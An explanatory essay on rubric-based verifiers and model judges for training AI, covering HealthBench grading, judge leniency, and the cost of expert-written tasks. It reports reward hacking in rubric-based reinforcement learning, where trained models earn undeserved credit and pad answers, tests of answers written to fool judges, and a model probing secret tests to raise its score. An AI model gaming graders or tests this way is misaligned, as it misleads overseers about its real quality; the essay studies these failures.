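Model judges often seem to mark a criterion as unmet when physicians accept that the answer implies it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9 percent of criteria as met, compared with 51.0 and 54.3 percent for two groups of physicians. By macro F1, it agreed with the two groups almost as well (0.759 on average) as they agreed with each other (0.772). But its errors were mostly in the direction of marking criteria unmet, while the differences between physicians largely cancelled out. *MedRealMM* (2026), another Chinese benchmark, reports that GPT-5 agreed with physicians less about desirable content (0.768 on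 a scale that corrects for chance) than about errors (0.920), because physicians gave credit more readily.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) suggests that developers cannot, in general, correct a judge's scores by a fixed amount, because its strictness can vary with the type of case. Of three leading judges applying the same rubrics, Claude was the harshest on published case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, giving an average of 71 percent where physicians gave 88. On cases from an emergency room, it was the most lenient.

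The obvious remedy is to write down more of what the criterion means. Han and Kim tried this without physicians. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the five HealthBench criteria on which their judges disagreed most, using the judges' reasons. The judges agreed with one another no more than before, and their agreement with physicians fell slightly, possibly by chance. When Han and Kim did the same with criteria for news summaries, the judges agreed more with one another but no more with human experts than before. The experiment shows that a model's rewrites failed to capture what the physicians had meant, but a physician who wrote out the missing part might do better.

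Zheng and colleagues had more success using examples to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, as a judge. After training on about 52,000 verdicts by physicians, its average macro F1 rose from 0.777 to 0.826, higher than GPT-5.1's. As with the soybean diagnoses, the experts' decisions contained information that their written statements had left out. The test answers came from models whose answers were not in the training data, but they apparently concerned the same 250 cases. The result therefore provides little evidence of how the judge would apply new criteria, which a developer adding new conversations would need it to do.

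### One rubric for one conversation

Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to only one conversation, whereas PUFF's rules applied to every patient. A rubric written for a question about chest pain can't be used to grade advice about a rash, so a physician has to write a new one. ClinConsensus has the same problem. Its 2,500 cases took 141 physicians to produce, and about 42 percent of its 75,000 entries are criteria that occur in only one case.

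The large number of criteria makes them hard to check. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original HealthBench rubrics and had nothing to do with Japan. Some criteria had the wrong sign, including one that deducted 8 points for useful first-aid instructions. One rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication. Hisada and colleagues blame such contradictions on physicians contributing separately, with nobody reconciling what they wrote. Builders of expert systems had the same problem when they assumed that an expert could add a rule without looking at the others.

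Correcting a HealthBench rubric improves only that rubric, whereas a correction to one of PUFF's rules carried over to every later patient. The judge is also hard to check thoroughly. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends comparing a judge with physicians separately for each criterion, because a judge that is reliable about factual completeness may be unreliable about safety. It cites a study in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. Such comparisons are practical for eleven criteria or for the 34 in HealthBench Consensus, but hardly for the 48,562 in the full HealthBench.

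Newer benchmarks have fewer cases and more review of each one. At least three physicians assessed every example in HealthBench Professional over three rounds, according to a review by OpenMFM (2026), and the benchmark has about a tenth as many cases as the original HealthBench. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests models on work in patients' electronic records. It has 100 tasks, each reviewed in several rounds by a panel of 11 physicians. Criteria also go out of date when medical guidelines change, and Hisada and colleagues cite Japan's 2025 guidelines on high blood pressure as an example.

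General criteria, such as the 34 consensus criteria, can be reused across many conversations, but they leave more for the judge to decide. To judge whether a model asked for more information when it needed to, the judge has to work out what the model needed to know, which is different for chest pain and for a rash. Physicians disagreed on 30.0 percent of items in this theme, the highest rate of any theme in OpenAI's data. General criteria can also leave the medical content untested. In ClinConsensus, models met 60.2 percent of the criteria that recur across cases, such as those on clear communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8 percent of those about the clinical content of the particular case.

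## What training does to written criteria

OpenAI built HealthBench's rubrics to grade finished models, whose answers don't change if the judge misreads some criteria. Training on rubrics changes the model in response to its scores, including the mistaken ones.

### From a rubric to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for such training from the data company Scale AI. The team collected about 20,000 medical questions and about as many science questions, each with a reference answer. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3-mini used the reference answers to write a rubric for each question, with 7.5 criteria on average. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, which the team weighted at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. An answer earns the points for a pitfall by avoiding it.

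One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the excess acid) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units. The reference answer is to give only about 150 units at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

Suppose the model gives three answers. The careful answer includes the calculation, recommends 150 units and explains why. The full-dose answer includes the same calculation but recommends all 780 units without a warning. The short answer just recommends about 150 units.

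| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Careful | Full dose | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Shows the multiplication, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No |
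| Interprets the base deficit as severe | 0.3 | No | No | No |
| Avoids giving the full amount without a warning | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **0.94** | **0.32** | **0.36** |

An answer's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight, so the careful answer gets 5.0/5.3 = 0.94. GRPO then compares each score with the group's average, as in the growth-rate task. The average here is 0.54, so training makes answers like the careful one more likely and answers like the other two less likely. In the actual runs, the model wrote 16 answers to each question and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

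The fourth criterion has two parts, and the full-dose answer meets only the first. If a lenient judge gives it credit anyway, its score rises to 2.4/5.3 = 0.45 and passes the short answer's, even though it recommends five times the dose in the reference answer.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up separate marks, but a single rating is harder to trace to particular criteria.

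### What the rubrics added

The simplest alternative to a rubric is to have the judge rate each answer from 1 to 10. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31 percent higher than a model trained on such ratings on HealthBench and 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31 percent gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26.

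GPT-4o-mini judged both the training attempts and the HealthBench answers, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from answers that suit this judge. This is less of a concern for the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, because its questions have fixed answers.

In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. They varied what the judge had to go on during training:

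| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The team concluded that expert guidance is crucial when a model writes the rubric. The guidance in this experiment was a reference answer, which added 3.9 points. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model derived from good answers. If this holds elsewhere, an expert could supply one good answer and have a model write the criteria, which would be much less work for the expert than writing the rubric. That would also fit the soybean experiment, in which the pathologists' diagnoses were more useful than their rules.

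Rubrics without pitfall criteria, which warn about mistakes, did exactly as well as full rubrics (37.2 percent), and rubrics without labels for importance did slightly better (38.8 percent). Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a pitfall criterion is useful only if it anticipates mistakes the model will actually make, which is hard to do.

### A lenient judge during training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much of the rise in a rubric score is real. Most of this team also works at Scale AI. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), whose verdicts were not used in training, scored the same answers with the same rubrics.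 Any gap between the panel's score and the training judge's score therefore had to come from the judges.

When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the score it gave kept rising almost to the end of training. The panel's score on the medical questions rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about halfway and then slipped to 0.36. The model's score on HealthBench, which has physician-written rubrics and used a different judge, followed a similar pattern, rising from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200 and falling to 27.7 percent by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.6 percent by then.

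To measure how many of the newly earned points were undeserved, the team also calculated, every 25 training steps, what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge, weighted by points, all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned better scores from the panel, but their share of undeserved new points grew just as much.

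When the team compared the judges with human experts on a fixed set of answers, GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of about 75 out of 100 and GPT-OSS-120B about 80. A developer could easily have overlooked such a modest difference, but the training run judged by GPT-4o-mini went into decline and the one judged by GPT-OSS-120B did not.

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits and had language models sort them by cause:

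- **Partly met criteria (36.0 percent).** The criterion has several parts and the judge accepts an answer that meets only some of them. The full-dose answer would benefit from this error.
- **Unstated content (34.6 percent).** The judge credits something the answer never states. For example, an answer recommends a test without giving the required reason, and the judge fills in the reason itself.
- **Loose matching (29.4 percent).** The answer covers the right topic but does not make the required claim. A criterion might require the statement that plasma increases more than red cells in pregnancy, and the judge accepts a general remark about blood volume.

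Physicians might agree with GPT-4o-mini rather than the panel in some of the cases where it credited unstated content, since they are often more willing than leading models to credit what an answer only implies. The decline on HealthBench is still evidence that the answers themselves got worse.

GPT-OSS-120B gave about a seventh as many undeserved credits. These credits stayed between 15 and 21 percent of new points in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. The remaining errors had nearly the same mix of causes. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might remove many of the partly met cases, but the experiment did not test this.

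Running three leading models throughout training is expensive, so the team looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write ten answers to each question, and measured the probability the same model assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability rose as the model learned to follow the rubric without seeing it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it stopped rising at roughly the point where the panel's score peaked.

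### Higher scores and worse answers

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves something out. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and compared its answers with those of the untrained model. With the rubrics in hand, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4 percent. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

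| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had almost tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation, made up 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight, while criteria for being correct or leaving something out made up only 8.6 percent. A model that adds more material will meet more of the inclusion criteria by chance, and it loses little of its score if some of the material is false or irrelevant. The share of disclaimer criteria that the model met rose from 26 to 60 percent. Longer answers also contained more false claims, mostly because they contained more claims overall.

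Even a careful author probably couldn't easily correct this imbalance. An expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not all the ways a bad answer can be wrong, padded or misleading. Physicians did somewhat better in HealthBench, where 22.5 percent of the weight goes to correctness and to things an answer should avoid. On HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

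The ratings without rubrics have their own bias. The panel's instructions were to rate conciseness, count false claims, and mark down an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong. These instructions were also a written standard, and they happened to cover what the rubrics had missed. No physician rated the answers, and the team trained only once in each setting. The drop in factual correctness is hard to dismiss, but different instructions might have produced a smaller overall decline.

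The experiment also suggests that much of the expertise is in the rubric itself. The panel scored the untrained model's answers at 0.75 when the medical rubric was in its prompt and 0.25 when it wasn't. No trained model reached 0.75 without seeing the rubric. About half of the rubrics' weight was for specific statements, so each rubric was nearly the right answer in list form. The growth-rate check, by contrast, contained a single number.

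### Criteria that come from reading the outputs

Someone writing a medical rubric has little reason to forbid 5,800-character answers until a model starts producing them. More generally, people need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they work out many of those criteria by grading. Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this problem "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) and observed that some criteria seem to depend on the particular outputs a person has seen. PUFF's physiologist similarly learned which rules were missing from wrong diagnoses.

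Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, built this kind of discovery into training. They started with human-written rubrics and noticed that these mostly described what a good answer should contain. In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that also includes an unnecessary fact about the solubility of calcium carbonate gets the same 9 points.

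Before each update, their method adds criteria as follows:

1. The current model writes eight answers to the question, and an earlier version of it writes eight more.
2. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and looks for differences that the rubric does not cover.
3. It turns the useful differences into new criteria with weights, then removes duplicates, which leaves about eight.
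4. The judge scores the current answers on the old and new criteria together.

One of the new criteria penalises an answer for over-specifying and listing too much, which is the fault that Mahmoud and colleagues later measured.

The team offers a mathematical reason to expect this to help. Suppose the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some written in the rubric and some not. Let *g* be the direction in which training would push the model if it used all of them, and *ĝ* the direction in which it pushes using the written ones alone. Then

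‖g − ĝ‖ ≤ S × (total weight of the unwritten criteria),

where *S* depends on how sensitive the model's outputs are to small changes in its weights. Writing down a missing criterion lowers this limit. But the result assumes that quality can in principle be broken down into such criteria and that the judge applies them correctly. Polanyi would reject the first assumption, and the experiments with GPT-4o-mini show how badly the second can fail.

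The method's largest gain was on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of another model. The model trained on the human-written rubrics alone won 46.4 percent of the comparisons, and the model trained with added criteria won 55.0 percent. The paper's claim of gains of up to 8 percentage points comes from this result. Judges tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval also has a version that corrects for length. On that version the gain was only from 28.0 to 30.4 percent. On GPQA-Diamond it was from 36.2 to 38.1 percent.

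The new criteria came from a model, so they are not evidence of what experts would have noticed. Asking experts instead would require about 45,000 comparisons (eight for each of the team's 1,864 expert-level training questions, over three passes through the data). At two minutes each, these would take almost 1,500 hours.

### Four criteria for 79,000 questions

A team at the investment company Vanguard used far less expert time. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite users' questions so that a search engine finds better documents. Experts looked at roughly 100 pairs of a question and a rewrite, graded each from 0 to 2 according to whether the retrieved documents answered the question, and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four criteria:

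- The rewrite preserves what the user wanted to know (weight 0.35).
- It keeps important names, numbers and dates (0.25).
- It is specific enough to find the right documents (0.25).
- It is a clean, single-line query (0.15).

A model judge marks each criterion 0, 1 or 2. A rewrite that gets a 2 on every criterion except specificity, where it gets a 1, scores 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.875. The reward combines this score with a graded measure of how well the search went. In the best run, the criteria contributed 15 percent of the reward and the search measure 85 percent.

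Part of the benefit of graded rewards is that they distinguish between failures. If a model succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸), and a reward of 0 or 1 then teaches it nothing. The team measured how often a group of eight attempts received different scores, along with the share of questions for which one of the first three passages contained the answer:

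| Reward used in training | Groups with different scores | Answer in the first three passages |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question, no rewriting) | n/a | 71.9% |
| Hit or miss | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search measure | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search measure and expert criteria | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 6 points is the difference between the hit-or-miss reward and the last row. The 2.1-point gain over not rewriting the question is more useful, because the hit-or-miss model did worse than that baseline. Nearly all of the 2.1 points come from the expert criteria. Two judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher when the reward included the criteria, which is some evidence against reward hacking.

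Four general criteria were enough here, whereas Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria did poorly on medical questions. Rewriting a query is a narrow task, and the search measure covered what was specific to each question by checking whether the passages contained a known correct answer. The team trained and tested on public questions with known answers, using 79,000 for training, rather than on the financial work that motivated the method. The experiment therefore shows that a little expert judgement can improve on an answer key, but not that it can replace one.

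### Whether checking is easier than doing

Wei's sudoku example draws on the common idea that checking is usually easier than doing. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputed this idea in a short 2022 essay, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thought the intuition came from what computer scientists call NP problems, which are, roughly, those whose solutions are easy to check. Because this group is chosen for easy checking, it is unsurprising that checking is easier than solving within it.

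Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can do this by writing a program that prints one word. Checking is much harder, because no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

One reply is that a buyer of such programs can avoid having to check every possible program by accepting only those with an obvious reason to stop, such as programs without loops. An honest programmer can easily comply. The cases that are impossible to check matter only if somebody designs programs to get past the check. On this view, a verifier's mistakes do much more harm when something is searching for them than when attempts rarely run into them.

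Rejecting everything doubtful works well where a strict rule is available. A checker that rejects all programs with loops wrongly rejects many programs but wrongly passes none, and Lean rejects any proof with a gap. But no simple feature guarantees that medical advice is good, so a judge that rejected all doubtful advice would reject almost all advice.

RL is a blind search that reinforces whatever scores well, without being directed at fooling the judge. In each medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model wrote about a million answers (12,519 questions, 16 answers each, five passes). The mix of judging errors hardly changed during training, so the model was probably triggering the judge's ordinary errors more often, not finding new kinds. With the better judge, there were fewer errors to find, and the share of undeserved credit did not grow.

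In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise say that a judge's errors only add noise to a test, but become an incentive for the model in RL. The Huawei team trained a model on questions about images and reduced the judge's role wherever possible. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a number, a language model only copies that value from the answer, and ordinary code compares it with the correct one. The team hides the correct value from the language model, which might otherwise report that value instead of the one in the answer.

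The team tested this on answers that other models had written to deceive the judge. The judge wrongly passed 18.0 percent of them with the code checks and 21.2 percent without. On ordinary answers, the two versions were almost equally accurate (95.0 and 95.3 percent), so a test on those alone would not have revealed the difference.

The Huawei team also gave no reward to any answer that failed an essential criterion, so that extra material could not make up for the failure. Under this rule, the full-dose answer to the bicarbonate question would score zero. The short answer recommends the right dose but would also score zero, because it leaves out the formula, which the rubric lists as essential too.

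All the models trained in these experiments were small, and the judges were often much more capable than the models they scored. A company training its most capable model has no judge that is much more capable than that model. The model may also search more deliberately for ways to raise its score, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it probed METR's secret tests.

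## The cost of verifiers for professional and research work

The rubrics in those training experiments were for questions that a model can answer in a page or two. Lawyers, analysts and researchers also produce spreadsheets, reports and working software that take days to make and contain much more to check. Some developers have professionals write a rubric for each task, as OpenAI did with physicians. Others divide a project into hundreds of small parts that each pass or fail, or ask experts to choose the better of two finished pieces of work. These comparisons require no written standard, but each one takes an expert's time.

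### Rubrics by lawyers and finance professionals

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 tasks collected for the data company Scale AI, 600 in finance and 500 in law. 182 professionals wrote the tasks, drawing on their own work and on questions from clients. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance professionals had a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or at least six years' experience. They also wrote a rubric for each of their own tasks, with 10 to 30 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. The rubrics contain 19,356 criteria in total, about 106 per professional.

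A second expert reviewed and edited the work, and an automated check looked for criteria that broke the team's rules. Each criterion had to cover only one thing, contain all the information needed to apply it, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer met it. At the end, experts who had not written the task accepted 93.9 percent of the criteria as accurate, relevant and well constructed.

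Experts agreed much less when they applied the criteria. Two experts marked answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 101 tasks, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.589. Kappa is 0 when graders agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The team's model judge, o4-mini, agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.603.

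The 93.9 percent figure also doesn't measure what a rubric leaves out, because the reviewers were judging criteria that had already been written. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two rubrics for the same case typically differed in length by 3.6 criteria. In one case, scores ranged from 0 to 100 percent because the annotators used different rubrics.

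Such rubrics are fairly cheap when the task is a single question. *LexRubric* (2026) reports paying legal experts $44.10 to $73.50 each to produce a reference answer and a rubric. Three experts worked on each question, so each question cost between $132 and $221. The expertise seems worth paying for. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a model judge's scores correlated with experts' grades at 0.627 when it had a rubric and at 0.204 when it had only a general prompt written by someone without financial training.

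Models might reduce the cost by writing the rubrics, as they did from reference answers in the medical experiments, but evidence on the quality of model-written rubrics is mixed. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that model judges using their own rubrics were right less than 60 percent of the time, while human-written rubrics raised the best accuracy to about 85 percent. The gap was largest for safety, where the models' rubrics rarely included a reason to refuse a request. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) tested a method that uses expert guidance and had more favorable results. Three analysts compared machine-written rubrics with experts' rubrics for 45 finance questions, and a majority preferred the expert's rubric for only five. However, the analysts were in-house and could tell the two kinds of rubric apart by their point scales. They also judged how the rubrics read, which is weaker evidence than a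 test of whether the rubrics scored answers correctly.

### Dividing a research paper into parts

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers without using the original code. The team wrote a rubric for each paper as a tree, with the paper's main contributions at the top. They kept dividing each contribution until an expert who knew the paper could check each part in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final parts, an average of 416 per paper.

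Each part passes or fails, and each level above gets the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose a paper has two main results with weights of 3 and 1. For the more important one, an agent writes the right code and runs it, but the numbers do not match the paper's, so it passes two of three equally weighted parts and scores 2/3. The agent never attempts the other result, which scores 0. The replication score is (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 0)/4 = 0.5.

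Two engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors corrected it and clarified what the paper had left vague. This took many tens of hours per paper over several weeks. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. They also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality, and OpenAI's o1 model could not produce a reliable one by itself. Starace and colleagues accept that other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid, since writing one requires judging which results matter most.

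Grading is expensive too. A person can need tens of hours to grade one attempt, and the team estimated that a human grader would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. Their model judge cost $66 and had an F1 score of 0.83 against human grades on a small set of attempts.

If a developer used one of these papers for training and the model made 64 attempts, the judge would cost about $4,200. The attempts themselves would cost another $25,600 if each cost $400, which is what the team paid for a 12-hour run of o1. A rubric that took 50 hours to write at $100 an hour would cost $5,000, much less than one round of attempts. For tasks of this size, a shortage of people who can write the rubric is probably a bigger obstacle than their pay.

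More recent projects reduce the human work by having a model draft the rubrics or by setting an easier task. For *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which tests how well a model can write up a paper, GPT-5.4 drafted the rubrics and researchers corrected them. *PaperGym* (2026) describes an automated process that turned papers into 20,000 training tasks, each with its own rubric. Writing 20,000 rubrics at 40 hours each, as for PaperBench, would take 800,000 hours. However, PaperGym's model only has to write a research plan, so the verifier doesn't test whether the plan works.

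Starace and colleagues expect that a more reliable judge would need fewer subdivisions because it could decide more on its own. *SA-Bench* (2026) may be a step in this direction. Its judge gives partial marks for each of a paper's claims, such as 0.25 if the code uses a different kind of algorithm from the paper's. But the more a rubric leaves to the judge, the more the score depends on the judge's interpretation, which caused problems with medical advice.

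### Choosing between finished pieces of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and other experts reviewed each task five times on average. For 220 of the tasks, experts then compared AI models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. They had to justify their choices, but nobody had to write criteria in advance.

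The comparisons were still slow. An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average, worth about $86 in wages, while doing the task took a professional 404 minutes, worth $361. Checking was easier than doing, as Wei's essay would predict, but it still took about a quarter of the time and wages. If a model made 64 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks and an expert compared every attempt with a human's work, the comparisons would cost about $55 million. A developer would instead have to train a reward model on fewer comparisons or use an automatic grader.

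Two experts agreed 70.8 percent of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one preferred a piece of work and the other called it a tie. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with experts 65.7 percent of the time. Since two graders choosing at random would agree about half the time, the grader's agreement with experts beyond chance was about three-quarters of the experts' agreement with one another. The grader was based on GPT-5 and agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's strongest models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. OpenAI did not consider it a full substitute for experts.

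The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts GPT-5.2 at about 71 percent. This improvement may make grading harder, since experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

*MKA* (2026) applies GDPval's measure of agreement to rubric verdicts on professional tasks. Three experts marked each criterion as pass or fail and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.996. The automatic grader's kappa with the experts was 0.911. Chance would have produced 57.6 percent agreement, so the grader must have matched the experts on about 96 percent of verdicts. Some of its false fails occurred because it required particular wording where an expert accepted an equivalent. The experts probably agreed much more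 than GDPval's because they judged whether a piece of work met a single criterion, rather than which piece was better overall.

Newer or larger models do not always grade more like humans. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares seven models' marks with teaching assistants' marks on up to 56 student projects. On a 100-point scale, GPT-6 Sol's marks averaged 48 points lower than the assistants', Claude Opus 5.5's averaged 41 points lower, and those of the small model Haiku 4.5 averaged only 6 points lower. The comparison was somewhat unfair because the models had a slightly different rubric and no record of what happened when the students' code ran.

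Harshness may matter less in training than these figures suggest. GRPO only compares attempts with one another, so taking 41 points off every attempt would change nothing. Ranking the attempts correctly matters more, and Opus 5.5 did this better than Haiku 4.5, with a correlation of 0.74 against 0.46. A harsh grader would do damage if it gave so many attempts a 0 that good and bad ones became indistinguishable.

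### The price of 10,000 tasks

Benchmarks need a few hundred tasks, and training needs many more. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for a piece published by early 2026, and several of them said most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. One founder of a company that builds environments had heard of tasks priced at $20,000, but such prices are rare and mostly for complex software engineering. An exclusive deal, in which the seller may not sell the same tasks to another AI company, costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

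At $200 to $2,000 each, 10,000 tasks cost $2 million to $20 million. At $20,000 each, which is rare, they would cost $200 million. The environments can cost extra. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and a good replica of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000, though hundreds of tasks can share one replica.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, compared the price of a task with the cost of training on it. They assumed that a training run makes 64 attempts at the task, each using 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text), at $15 per million tokens. That costs $480 per run, or $2,400 if a developer uses the task in five runs. They argued that paying only $100 for a task would be foolish, because a poor task wastes expensive computing. Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks, so it benefits if customers accept this argument. The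 $15 is the price at which an AI company sells tokens, which is probably higher than the cost of producing them. But their main point holds even if computing costs half as much, because training on a task would still cost more than buying most tasks.

The best-documented figure for an expert system is for PUFF, which took less than 50 hours of its physician's time. At $100 an hour, that would be under $5,000. At the low end of the usual price range, 10,000 tasks would cost as much as the expert's time on 400 such systems, and at the high end, as much as on 4,000. This exaggerates the difference, because the price of a task includes engineering, management and profit, while the 50 hours leave out the engineers who questioned the physician and wrote the rules. PUFF was also a narrow program that read a few measurements, whereas a trained language model can take a request in ordinary language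 and use the same skills on other work.

Hours are easier to compare than prices. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) reports about 1,200 person-hours for 120 tasks, six for each of 20 kinds of financial work. *90% of human expertise is not verifiable*, an article by the training-data supplier Pareto, says one expert might spend 30 to 40 hours on a single task and the whole process can take four weeks.

| | Documented effort | What it covers |
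|---|---|---|
| PUFF | Under 50 hours of one physician's time | Every patient who has the lung tests |
| FinEvo-Bench | About 60 person-hours | One kind of financial work, with six tasks |
| PaperBench | Many tens of hours | One research paper |
| Pareto's example | 30 to 40 hours of one expert's time | One training task |

Pareto's tasks must be among the more expensive ones, because an expert who received all of a $2,000 price for 40 hours of work would earn only $50 an hour.

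In FinEvo-Bench, the six tasks of each kind share a rubric, which saves work. The rubric comes from the professional procedure for that kind of work, so the experts still had to state much of the procedure. They could leave out more than PUFF's physician could, because a language model applies the rubric and the rubric accepts answers structured in different ways.

### What decides the total

Whether verifiers are cheaper overall depends less on the price of one task than on how many a developer needs. A rough formula for the total is

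F × n × (1 − s) × p × (1 + kq),

where *F* is the number of fields, *n* the number of tasks each field would need by itself, *s* the share of those that become unnecessary because training in one field carries over to another, and *p* the price of a task. The developer has to repair a share *k* of the tasks after delivery, and each repair costs a share *q* of the original price.

Suppose a developer wants to cover 20 fields with 500 tasks each, at $1,000 per task. With no carry-over and no repairs, the total is $10 million. If carry-over makes half the tasks unnecessary, but 30 percent of the rest need repairs at half the original price, the total falls to $5.75 million. If there is no carry-over and 70 percent of the tasks need repairs at that price, the total rises to $13.5 million.

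The figure of 500 tasks per field may be far too low. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, and the medical and search-query experiments also used thousands of questions for a single field. At $200 to $2,000 each, DeepSeek's tasks would have cost between $4.9 million and $49 million. At the 4.5 cents per task of SWE-Factory's automated method, they would have cost about $1,100. The difference shows how much a field gains from having a large store of past work with tests already attached. But those runs don't show how many tasks were necessary, because developers have little reason to limit the number when tasks are cheap. A few carefully made tasks might teach as much as many cheap ones, as Erdil and colleagues expect.

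There is little evidence that training on one kind of task improves a model's performance on others. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that draw on common skills, so that practice on one helps with others. An environment builder observed that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less. Models trained on *PaperGym*'s research plans also improved on outside tests, but those tests were still about research. Nobody has shown that training on tax returns makes a model better at, say, reviewing contracts, and if it doesn't, a developer has to pay for each profession's verifiers separately.

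Tasks often need repairs. Pareto reports that about 70 percent of the tasks in one data science project needed changes to reach the right difficulty, often defined as between one and seven successes in ten attempts. An environment builder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to protect a task against reward hacking. The price of a task normally covers repairs made before delivery, but review can miss faults. SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath had both been reviewed, yet later audits found faults in about 30 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Pro and about 42 percent of those in FrontierMath.

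Quality control is also the hardest part to expand. One founder said that experts aren't very hard to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. Another interviewee worried about contractors secretly using a language model to write the tasks. On PUFF, a few engineers worked with one physician and could see every rule. But if a company buys 10,000 tasks from hundreds of people, nobody can read them all closely, and the experts who could judge them are themselves expensive to hire.

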